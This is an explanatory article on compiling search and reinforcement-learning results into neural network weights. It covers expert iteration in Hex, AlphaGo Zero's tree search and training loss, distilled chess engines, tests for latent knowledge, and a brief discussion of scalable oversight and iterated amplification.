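# Compiling search and reinforcement-learning discoveries back into model weights

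## What it means to move a search result into a model's weights

Compiling a search result into a model's weights means training a neural network to immediately give an answer that once took a long computation to find. The practice developed in game-playing programs, where a search finds good moves and a network learns to imitate them. Developers of large language models now do something similar with proofs, programs and worked solutions. These results can come from an explicit search, which tries and compares many options before answering, or from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of the ones that succeeded. This is often called "amortizing" the search, as in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019), because the developer runs the search once, during training, and every later use benefits from it.

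### A worked case: Hex

Hex is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a pair of opposite edges. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, started with a program that was given only the rules. To choose a move on a 9×9 board, the program used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), simulating 10,000 games from the current position. The simulations favoured moves that had done well, with a bonus for moves rarely tried, and ended in random play. The program then played the first move it had explored most. A strong move may look unremarkable at first and stand out only after its wins have accumulated over thousands of simulations.

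Anthony and his co-authors then trained a neural network on the search's choices. A network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Here the input is the board, and the output, called a policy, is a probability for every legal move. The network does one forward pass and plays the most probable move, without simulating anything. After training on 400,000 example positions, it won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, about as many as it would win against an equal player.

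Training one system to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. Here the search is the teacher and the network is the student, though Anthony and colleagues call them the "expert" and the "apprentice". After the first 100,000 positions, the network's top move matched the search's in only about half of the test cases. Presumably many Hex positions offer several moves of similar strength, so a network can often disagree with the search without playing much worse. The weights acquired a general ability to pick strong moves, but one has to test whether they hold any particular move.

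The case also needs a verifier, an automatic check that a result is right. The rules of Hex provide an excellent one, because a finished game always has exactly one winner. For a computer program the verifier might be a set of unit tests, and for a mathematical proof it is a proof checker.

### The loop

One round of distillation gives a faster player. The larger gains come from repetition, which Anthony and his co-authors named expert iteration:

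1. Search. The current model, with extra computation, looks for better answers than it gives by itself.
2. Check. A verifier scores what the search found.
3. Train. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good finds directly.
4. Search again, with the better model as guide.

In Hex, the network guides the search through a bonus in the search formula for moves to which it gives a high probability. The bonus shrinks as simulations accumulate, so the network's probabilities influence the search most early on, and the simulation results matter more later. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain one. Running the network made each simulation take about twice as long, so the fair comparison is with a plain search given twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of games against the original plain search.

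The student also answers in one forward pass. It has a policy even for positions that nobody searched, whereas a search works out one position at a time and keeps nothing to use on the next.

How much a model can learn from a round depends on how far the search improves on the model. If the search mostly returns the model's own first preference, training on it changes little. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns anyone with limited computing power that small searches can produce many positions but very little new information. The useful searches overturn the model's first preference, for example by finding a strong reply to a move that looked attractive.

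Checking can also apply to the whole player. The Go program AlphaGo Zero adopted a new version only if it beat the old one (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Anthony and his co-authors lacked the resources to run such matches and found that they did not need them.

Something gets lost on the way into the weights. A search of 10,000 simulations builds a tree of moves, replies and counter-replies, and Anthony and colleagues kept well under a kilobyte of it per position. Their training loss shows what survived:

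$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $n(s,a)/n(s)$ is the share of simulations in position $s$ that began with move $a$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives that move. On a 9×9 board, there are at most 81 of these shares per position. They show how strongly the search preferred one move to another, but not which reply made the rejected move bad.

The team also trained a network on the chosen move alone. It predicted the search's choices about as well as the network trained on the shares, but was some 50 Elo points weaker (a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). The shares probably helped because the student can learn from them which mistakes matter.

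### Storing the result or storing the habit

A language model can search by writing a chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, in which it may try an approach, run into an error and start over. Training can store the outcome of this search in the weights, so that the model answers correctly without writing the reasoning and uses less computation. It can also store the habit of searching, so that the model writes longer or better reasoning each time. This usually uses more computation, and the model still has to find the answer again whenever it is asked.

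*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of storing results. The researchers had a 27-billion-parameter model reason about 39,279 questions with fixed answer options and recorded the probabilities it gave the options after reasoning. They then trained the same model to give those probabilities in its first answer token. The targets used no human-labelled answers. On their benchmark of nearly 11,000 questions, the original model scored 73.8% without reasoning and 79.5% with it, while the trained model scored 79.2% without reasoning.

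Both kinds of storage can happen in one training run. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trained a model to judge and revise its own answers, and its responses grew longer and filled up with phrases of self-correction. A second phase then distilled the model into itself. Accuracy kept rising while the responses shrank to about half their length. In one example, the first-phase model made a mistake, said so in the exact words of its training data, and started over to reach the right answer. The final model avoided the mistake. Distillation had turned part of the habit of revising into stored results, but only part, since asking the final model to revise its answers still improved them.

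The two are not always easy to tell apart. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at answering factual questions from memory. That looks like a habit, a better way of recalling what the model already knows. But in one model the reasoning grew only from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and the researchers could not say exactly how it had improved. Sometimes the model just seemed to guess better after reasoning briefly.

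### Four tests

Suppose someone claims that a particular result now sits in a model's weights. There are four ways to check.

1. The model produces the result in a forward pass. Example: the Hex network plays the strong move with no simulation.
2. The model produces it after written reasoning. Example: a language model names the venue of a band's first show, but only after writing down what it can recall of the band's early years.
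3. A probe reads the result from the model's activations, and an intervention shows that the model uses it. Example: a small classifier reads from inside a chess network the move it will need after the opponent's reply, and cutting the connection that carries this information makes the right first move less likely.
4. Training on a weak supervisor's labels brings it out. Example: a strong model, after training on a weaker model's flawed answers to chess puzzles, solves more puzzles than the weaker model can.

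The probe must be paired with an intervention because its classifier can detect information that the network contains but doesn't use, or can compute part of the answer itself. Researchers therefore also run the same probe on a network with random weights, to measure how well it performs when the network has learned nothing.

Weak labels also provide a test, because a strong model that is right where its labels were wrong cannot have learned those answers from the labels. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a version of this for small two-layer networks: training on a weak model's output can draw out features that the strong model acquired in pretraining, while the strong model keeps its other abilities. Their experiments use synthetic data, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of it happens in large models.

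### Why the tests disagree

Written reasoning often succeeds where a single forward pass fails. Duan and colleagues' single-pass training nearly closed this gap on average, but the results varied by task. It recovered most of what reasoning adds on tasks such as recognising a user's intent or labelling an emotion, but a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of hard exam questions. Their explanation is that reasoning on the easier tasks consists of weighing the options against each other, which one set of probabilities can capture, while the exam questions require intermediate steps that training on the final answer does not reproduce.

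The gap persists even for plain facts, which need no intermediate steps. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they otherwise practically cannot. The extra tokens give the model more room to compute, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

A correct answer after reasoning also doesn't show whether the answer was stored in the model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses the example of where the band Oasis played their first show. A model might have the answer stored in its weights and need some context to retrieve it, or it might infer an answer it never stored by reasoning from the band's home city to a club there that was known for early gigs.

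A model's activations can contain an answer that the model doesn't output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess network trained to match the share of visits its own search gives each move. They read the move each layer would choose if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. Probes and interventions showed that the network's look-ahead worked normally in these positions.

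When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the teacher was not the source of the error either. The network had most likely never seen these positions in training, and it seems to have applied a preference for safe play that is sensible in most games. Pushing the activations away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, the same push solved about a third, so some of the effect may come from more aggressive play in general. Even so, a test of the output alone would have counted the lost solutions as absent from the network.

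Language models show an extreme form of this. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares scores for candidate answers, derived from a model's internal computations, with the answers the model writes. In some cases the internal score identified the correct answer perfectly, yet the model almost never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such a score shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

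A failed probe proves little about what a model can do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a strong language model's final activations and reached 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same correct labels reached 82%, so the model was capable of ten points more than a linear probe could extract. Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels can also miss abilities, because the strong model may learn to copy the weaker one's mistakes.

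### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

These distinctions matter most when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

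Much of the experimental evidence concerns knowledge that models absorbed from human text. The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues are the standard example. Their strong model had very likely read questions much like the test questions, with good human answers, so a weak supervisor only had to point it towards something familiar. The team raises this problem and calls it "pretraining leakage". Knowledge gained through reinforcement learning may never have appeared in any text, and they expect it to be harder to draw out. Search produces such knowledge, as when AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and arrived at what Silver and Hassabis call "unconventional strategies".

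The expectation is still an intuition, and Burns and his co-authors report one result that points the other way. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels, and those models performed much better than AlexNet. The result is mildly encouraging, but any human supervisor can see what is in a photograph, and we can't assume the same about a move or a proof that only a search has found.

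A verifier helps wherever one exists. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, however strange the method that found it, and a Hex player who doubts a move can rerun the search and look at the replies. But a verifier covers only what it checks. Burns and his co-authors give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which a supervisor must judge for whether it does what the user wanted and whether it is safe to run. Unit tests can pass without settling either question, and if the model produced the code directly from its weights, without a search, there is no record of alternatives to consult.

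## Training a network to imitate its own search in games

Board games suit expert iteration well because a program can simulate any line of play exactly and every game ends with a result. Most of what researchers know about the procedure comes from Hex, Go and chess, where they could vary one part at a time and measure the effect on playing strength.

### The algorithm

The loop can start from any network. In round $i$, Anthony and colleagues generate positions by having the latest network, $\hat\pi_{i-1}$, play against itself. The search $\pi^*_{i-1}$, which that network guides, provides a target for each position. They then train the next network, $\hat\pi_i$, on these position-target pairs, and that network guides the next search, $\pi^*_i$.

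In each round, the search's lead over the network limits how much the next network can gain by imitation. The actual gain depends on how close the new network comes to the search's strength after training. If a search is 200 Elo stronger than its network, and training leaves the new network 50 Elo short of the search, the new network is 150 Elo stronger than the old one.

In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) ran expert iteration in Hex with three different searches. When the searches played with the same networks, MCTS was on average about 20 Elo stronger than a search that adjusts the network's weights during play, which was about 65 Elo stronger than plain Monte Carlo simulation. The networks trained with these searches ranked in the same order, even when they played without any search, and small differences between the searches had compounded over the rounds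 of training. But if a stronger search is slow enough, a weaker, faster one can make up the difference by running more rounds.

### How the search uses the network

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the version in AlphaGo Zero. Its network outputs the policy $p$ and a value $v$, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Each simulation has three steps.

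1. Select. Starting from the current position, the search follows the tree downwards, at each position $s$ taking the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

2. Expand. When the search reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the network runs once and supplies a policy and a value for it.
3. Back up. The search adds this value to the running average of every move on the path and raises each move's visit count by one.

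In the formula, $Q$ is the average value found below the move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the move's visit count, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term serves the same purpose as the bonus in the Hex search and shrinks as the move gets more visits. The Hex program at first had no value network and judged positions by random play.

Averaging also protects against the network's mistakes. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out that errors in individual evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree. Traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass a single evaluation up to the root, and that evaluation can easily be the one with the biggest error.

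### Why the visit counts are a better policy

Take a position with three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose that the moves are really worth 0.04, 0.14 and 0.40, so the network's least favourite is the best. In a real search the estimates of $Q$ shift as the tree grows, but here each simulation returns the same value for a move every time. With $c = 1$ and untried moves starting at $Q = 0$, the formula spends its first eleven simulations on the first two moves. It tries the third move on the twelfth and soon concentrates on it. After 100 simulations, it has produced these counts:

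| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average value $Q$ | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Visits | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Selection score | 0.415 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

Picking moves with the network's probabilities gives an expected value of about 0.11, compared with 0.32 when picking them in proportion to their visit counts in the search.

The three scores end up nearly equal because the search keeps visiting whichever move has the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's bonus. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses this to describe the policy that the visits approach. If $u$ is the common score and $N$ the total number of visits, setting the scores equal gives approximately

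$$\pi(a) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{P(a)}{u - Q(a)}$$

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's search approximately finds the policy that maximises expected $Q$ minus a penalty for departing from the network's policy. This explains why the search improves on the network's policy: that policy is itself a candidate and has no penalty, so the best candidate must have an expected $Q$ at least as high.

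The argument is incomplete because it uses the search's estimates of $Q$ rather than the true values of the moves. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) therefore claims improvement only if the value estimates are sufficiently accurate.

The visit counts also partly reflect the probabilities the network gave the moves before the search. In the example, move 2 is better than move 1 but has fewer visits, because the network gave it half the probability it gave move 1. This effect shrinks as the number of simulations grows. When there are few simulations, the 2020 paper recommends training on the exact solution of the optimisation problem instead of on the counts.

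### The loss and the scale

AlphaGo Zero turns the visit counts into a target policy $\pi(a) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. The number $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the target favours the most visited move. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 otherwise. The first term trains the value, the second trains the policy, and the third keeps the weights small so that the network does not overfit. The constant $c'$ is unrelated to the $c$ in the selection formula.

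For the three moves above, $\tau = 1$ gives the target (0.15, 0.10, 0.75). The policy term, known as the cross-entropy, starts at

$$-(0.15\ln 0.60 + 0.10\ln 0.30 + 0.75\ln 0.10) \approx 1.92 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's raw score is simply $p(a) - \pi(a)$, so training raises the score of any move that the search visited more often than the network expected. If each step changes the raw scores by exactly this difference, the policy moves as follows:

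| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.92 |
| After 1 step | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| After 2 steps | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| After 3 steps | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Perfect match | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The loss can't fall below 0.73 because the target divides its probability among three moves. A real network's loss will usually stay above this minimum, since the same weights must also predict moves for every other position.

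In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Its network received 700,000 updates, each on 2,048 positions, for a total of about 1.4 billion positions counting repeats. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same loss with 800 simulations per move and played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

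AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new version win more than 55% of 400 test games. It kept updating one network and always used the latest version. AlphaZero still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so the requirement was apparently unnecessary, although the two programs differed in other ways. The loop doesn't need the rules of the game for its simulations either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in MuZero, which looks ahead using a learned model that also improves with training.

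### What the network should imitate

The simplest target is the move the search chose, which amounts to setting $\tau$ close to zero. In the example, this target would be (0, 0, 1), and training would push the probabilities of the other two moves towards zero. If the visits had been split 51 to 49 between two moves, training would still push the less-visited move's probability towards zero, even though the choice between them hardly matters.

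This fits the Hex comparison. Anthony and colleagues measured nearly equal prediction errors, 47.0% for the network trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visit shares, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. Visit shares should also help the next search, which uses the network's probabilities for all moves, including those the current search rejected.

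Accuracy at predicting a teacher's moves is a poor guide to how well a student network plays. In AlphaGo Zero, combining the policy and value in one network slightly lowered move-prediction accuracy but made the program about 600 Elo stronger.

### Whose positions to search

A student trained only on positions from its teacher's games gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. One weak move can lead it into a position unlike anything in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. DAGGER addresses this by letting the student play and labeling the positions that arise with the moves the teacher would choose.

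Anthony and his co-authors took their first 100,000 Hex positions from games played by a search with 1,000 simulations a move, then added three batches of 100,000 from the network's own games. A 10,000-simulation search supplied the training target for every position. The additional batches made the network 120 Elo stronger, but they also quadrupled the data, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from using the network's positions. Letting the network choose the moves also took much less computation than running a search for each one.

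AlphaGo Zero trains on positions from games in which the search plays both sides. To keep the games varied, it picks each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, and after that it plays the most visited move. It uses positions from throughout each game, whereas the Hex team took one position per game so that their examples would be independent. The Hex team only had to search the position they kept, but AlphaGo Zero searches every position to choose its moves, so keeping only one would waste the other searches.

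### Whether to keep old data

In the basic algorithm, each round discards the old dataset and starts a new one. This wastes a lot of computation, because most of the computing time goes into the searches that produce the data. Keeping the old data also has a drawback, because some of its targets come from searches with weaker networks.

The Hex experiments compared three ways of building the training set. The batch version ran three rounds with 243,000 new positions each. The second version added only 24,300 positions per round and trained on the latest 243,000. The third kept every position and enlarged the dataset by 10% each round. Both versions that kept old data did much better than the batch version, and the one that kept everything was perhaps slightly better than the other.

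The advantage probably comes from the shorter rounds. The network can start guiding better searches after 24,300 new positions instead of 243,000, so data quality improves sooner, and outdated targets seem to do little harm by comparison. AlphaGo Zero, which generated far more games, used a window of the most recent 500,000 games.

### Comparison with REINFORCE and matches against MoHex

Reinforcement learning can also improve a network without any search. In the classic method, REINFORCE, the network plays complete games, and training makes the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. Good moves in a lost game therefore become less likely along with the bad ones.

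Anthony and his co-authors started REINFORCE and expert iteration from the same Hex network and ran each five times. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved in every round, with little variation between runs. They suggest that REINFORCE can learn plans that only work against the current opponent, whereas a tree search considers several replies to each move it recommends. The comparison measured time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the time the search spent playing random games.

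In a longer run, they trained a policy alone on about 550,000 positions, then added a value output and collected another 7.4 million searched moves. The value output clearly helped. Later networks, playing without search, beat the full searches from earlier in the run.

The finished program, using its search, played MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-built theorem prover to rule out bad moves, while the new program started with only the rules of Hex. Using 10,000 simulations a move, the new program won 75.3% of games when MoHex also used 10,000, 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds a move.

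The team could not obtain MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo stronger on a larger board. A score of 75.3% corresponds to a lead of only about 190 Elo, so it is unclear whether the team's program would have beaten MoHex 2.0. The 2019 version of expert iteration, which adjusts the network's weights during search, beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board.

### How the loop fails

The loop can stall or make the network worse when the search is no better than the network. This can happen when the search is too short. After ten simulations in the three-move example, the visit counts are 6, 4 and 0, so the target is (0.60, 0.40, 0). Training on this target would teach the network not to play the third move, which is the best, because the search never tried it. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee an improvement when the number of simulations is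 small.

A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this. According to *MiniZero* (2023), the variant adds a random number to the network's raw score for each move, keeps the few highest-scoring moves as candidates, and divides the simulations among them in phases, dropping the weaker candidates as it goes. Its training target uses the average values of the moves it tried and the value network's estimates for the rest, so a move that the search didn't have time to try no longer counts as worthless. Researchers are still working on these rules, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several in chess and 9×9 Go, using the same networks for every player so that only the rule differs.

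Bad value estimates can also spoil a long search by concentrating its visits on overrated moves. Values are harder to learn than policies, because a game provides a policy target for every position searched but only one result. The Hex team estimated that they would need more than 100,000 independent games to train a value network without severe overfitting. Playing that many with the search was impractical, so they used games between copies of the student.

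The search also tends to improve less on the network's own play as the network gets stronger. In their 2019 experiments, Anthony and colleagues ran the same MCTS with networks from the start, middle and end of one training run. The search added about 481 Elo to the early network, 244 to the middle one and 171 to the final one. Each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale, so the comparison is rough, but the final network evidently had less to learn from a search of that size.

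Too little exploration at the root, the position where the search begins, causes a different failure. Suppose the network gives the best of the three moves a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10. Move 2 always scores at least 0.14, so the search won't try the best move until $0.001\sqrt{N}$ exceeds 0.14, which takes more than 19,600 simulations. A search of 1,600 simulations never visits the move, so the network learns to give it an even lower probability, and each new round reinforces the mistake.

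AlphaGo Zero prevents this by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the root before each search. Each move's new probability is 75% the network's value and 25% a random number, drawn so that a few moves get most of the random share. If our neglected move draws 0.4, its probability rises to about 0.10 and the search will soon try it. The Hex program needed no noise, because its selection formula makes the search try every move at the root at least once.

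The student network can also be too small to learn what the search finds. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained different networks on the same two million games from an earlier run. Replacing a 12-layer network with a deeper residual network, a more modern design, made the resulting player more than 600 Elo stronger. The weaker network had failed to retain much of what the search results contained, though size may not explain the whole difference because the design changed too. A larger network also slows every simulation, so the extra strength has to outweigh the lost speed.

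### Iterated amplification and distillation

Soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a similar method to train systems to do what people want, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. His proposal alternates between two steps. Amplification calls a weak model many times to produce a better answer than a single call would. Distillation trains the model to give the better answer directly. AlphaGo Zero uses tree search for amplification. Outside games, a model might break a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers.

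Christiano was interested in expert iteration because it needs only a procedure that improves a policy, not a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises a numerical reward, and it is unclear how to write one that captures what people care about. If the improvement procedure also preserved the policy's good intentions, repeating it could produce a system that is both very capable and safe. Christiano did not think tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would preserve them, but he thought letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might.

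His description of AlphaGo Zero contains some minor errors, which the LessWrong user fig corrected in *fig s shortform*. Christiano describes a search that plays simulated games to the end to see who wins, but AlphaGo Zero's search stops at the edge of its tree and relies on the value network. He also seems to describe training the network first and adding search later, as in the original AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero uses search from its first random games. Neither correction undermines his proposal, and the second supports it, because repeated amplification requires search to be part of training.

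Distillation could go wrong even if amplification works. In a comment on the essay, the user Ofer pointed out that an arbitrary training step is not safe and called making it safe the hardest part of the approach. A student may match its teacher on the training data but behave differently on other inputs.

The main objection is that a network could train on its own search forever without learning anything about the game. Suppose AlphaGo Zero's search and training data never included a finished game, and its value output was trained on the search's own averages. A network that scored every position as 0 would match those averages perfectly. Because all moves would look equal, the search's visits would follow the network's existing policy, and the training target would repeat that policy. Training on actual game results prevents this, because the loss penalises a prediction of 0 whenever somebody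 wins.

Charlie Steiner argued in the comments on the 2019 repost of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that tree search can amplify a policy because "eventually someone actually wins the game". Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Steiner later withdrew part of his comment because he had misunderstood how iterated amplification would break tasks down, but he stood by the point about winning. Another user, Gurkenglas, asked whether iterated amplification is also grounded, since at some stage the model has to answer without consulting more copies of itself. Steiner agreed that this applies when training data is collected. But he replied that during amplification, a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, while a model answering questions has no such signal.

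The objection is weaker where a verifier exists. But a research plan or a piece of advice may have no equivalent of a game's final score, and several rounds of amplification could make the answers more consistent with each other without making them better.

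## How much of the search a single network pass can replace

Expert iteration makes a network stronger, but the improvement alone doesn't show how much of the search has moved into the weights. To measure that, researchers can play the trained network with its search switched off and compare it with the same network before training and with a player that searches. If $R$ is a measure of strength, the share of the gap that training has closed is

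$$\text{share} = \frac{R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{search}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A network that starts at 1,000 Elo, reaches 2,200 without search and plays at 2,600 with it has closed 1,200 of the 1,600 points between its starting strength and its strength with search, or 75%. This percentage depends on the measure of strength and the search used for comparison, which is usually the trained network's own but could also be the one that produced the training data.

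### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues tested the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, in a tournament with five seconds per move. With search, it had a rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played its most probable move without search, had a rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower. It was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors, so one forward pass had replaced nearly all of that older program's search.

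The tournament did not include an untrained network, so the share of the gap that training closed depends on a guess at that network's rating. The share is 59% if the rating is 0 and 70% if it is −2,000. The remaining gap in points doesn't depend on this guess.

On the Elo scale, a player who is $D$ points weaker has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

For $D = 2130$, this is about one win in 211,000 games. (The paper prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would give one in about 200, but its statement that 200 points means a 75% chance of winning only fits base 10.)

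The estimate that the network would win once in 211,000 games comes from the rating gap, not from a match of that length. Much of that gap comes from a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. Adding up the steps assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C by a predictable and even larger margin. Games between related programs can also exaggerate differences. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human champions in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". It is safe to conclude only that the network almost never beats its own search.

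### Why the Hex network did so much better

Anthony and colleagues' Hex network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. With that few games, its true strength could be from about 30 Elo below the search to 80 above it, but it clearly closed most or all of the gap with the search.

The two results are compatible because the searches were very different. The Hex network played the plain search, which relied on random play, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search uses the trained network and gets stronger whenever the network does. The network-guided Hex search scored 97% against the plain search, a lead of about 600 Elo, so the Hex network was level with the plain search but nearly 600 points behind the guided one.

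The later Hex networks beat the full searches from earlier in training, so they closed more than 100% of the gap to those searches. A network closes the gap to its own current search only when searching no longer helps.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took 10 million games played on Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million weights.

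The model scores each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the best one, so it typically uses about 30 passes per move but does not explore the opponent's replies. In fast games on Lichess, its rating was 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and his co-authors suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games that a program would continue, because ratings in the two groups are not closely comparable, and because programs are better at punishing tactical mistakes.

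In a tournament against the Stockfish set-up that had produced its training data, the model was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711, which implies an expected score of about 8.5% for the model. The model solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the model's training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Some of the model's weaknesses have little to do with the limits of a forward pass. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It also has trouble finishing won games, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was overwhelmingly won, so the rating partly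 depends on search.

Other weaknesses look more like a failure to calculate ahead. In most of its losses to other programs, the model lost because of one tactical blunder. A smaller version's rating also fell from 2,054 to 1,539 with the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, which suggests that much of its skill depended on familiar types of position.

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search:

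| | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, policy only | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Elo, value of each legal move | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| Elo, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |
| Puzzles solved, policy only | 56.1% | 88.6% |
| Puzzles solved, 400 simulations | 95.6% | 99.6% |

An untrained network would solve almost no puzzles, so one can calculate the share of the search that a single pass replaces with little guesswork. That share is about 59% for AlphaZero's policy and 89% for Leela's. In Elo, AlphaZero's policy is 693 points behind its search, and Leela's is 566 points behind. Evaluating the position after each legal move recovers 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also notes that looking one move ahead with a value network beats taking the move from a policy.

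Newer networks gain more playing strength from a single pass. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a 243-million-weight transformer on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. They changed how the network represents relations between squares, because a bishop, for example, may matter more to a distant square on its diagonal than to the square next to it. Its policy reached a rating of 2,347 with one pass per move, slightly above Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, with about a thirtieth of the computation. Evaluating every legal move added only 38 points.

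A single pass can also judge a position correctly when a long search doesn't. In one game, Leela was losing but could set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as clearly won. Monroe and Chalmers picked this example to illustrate the network's style, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

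Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, where they give a released Leela transformer a single-pass rating of 2,374. They avoid calling it a grandmaster because nobody has tested such networks in long games, and almost all the evidence from games against people comes from fast online chess. The exception is a 5–0 result against one player rated above 2,100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

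The 3,444 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes for Leela with search comes from a different rating list than the 2,374, with different opponents, so the difference between the two numbers is meaningless.

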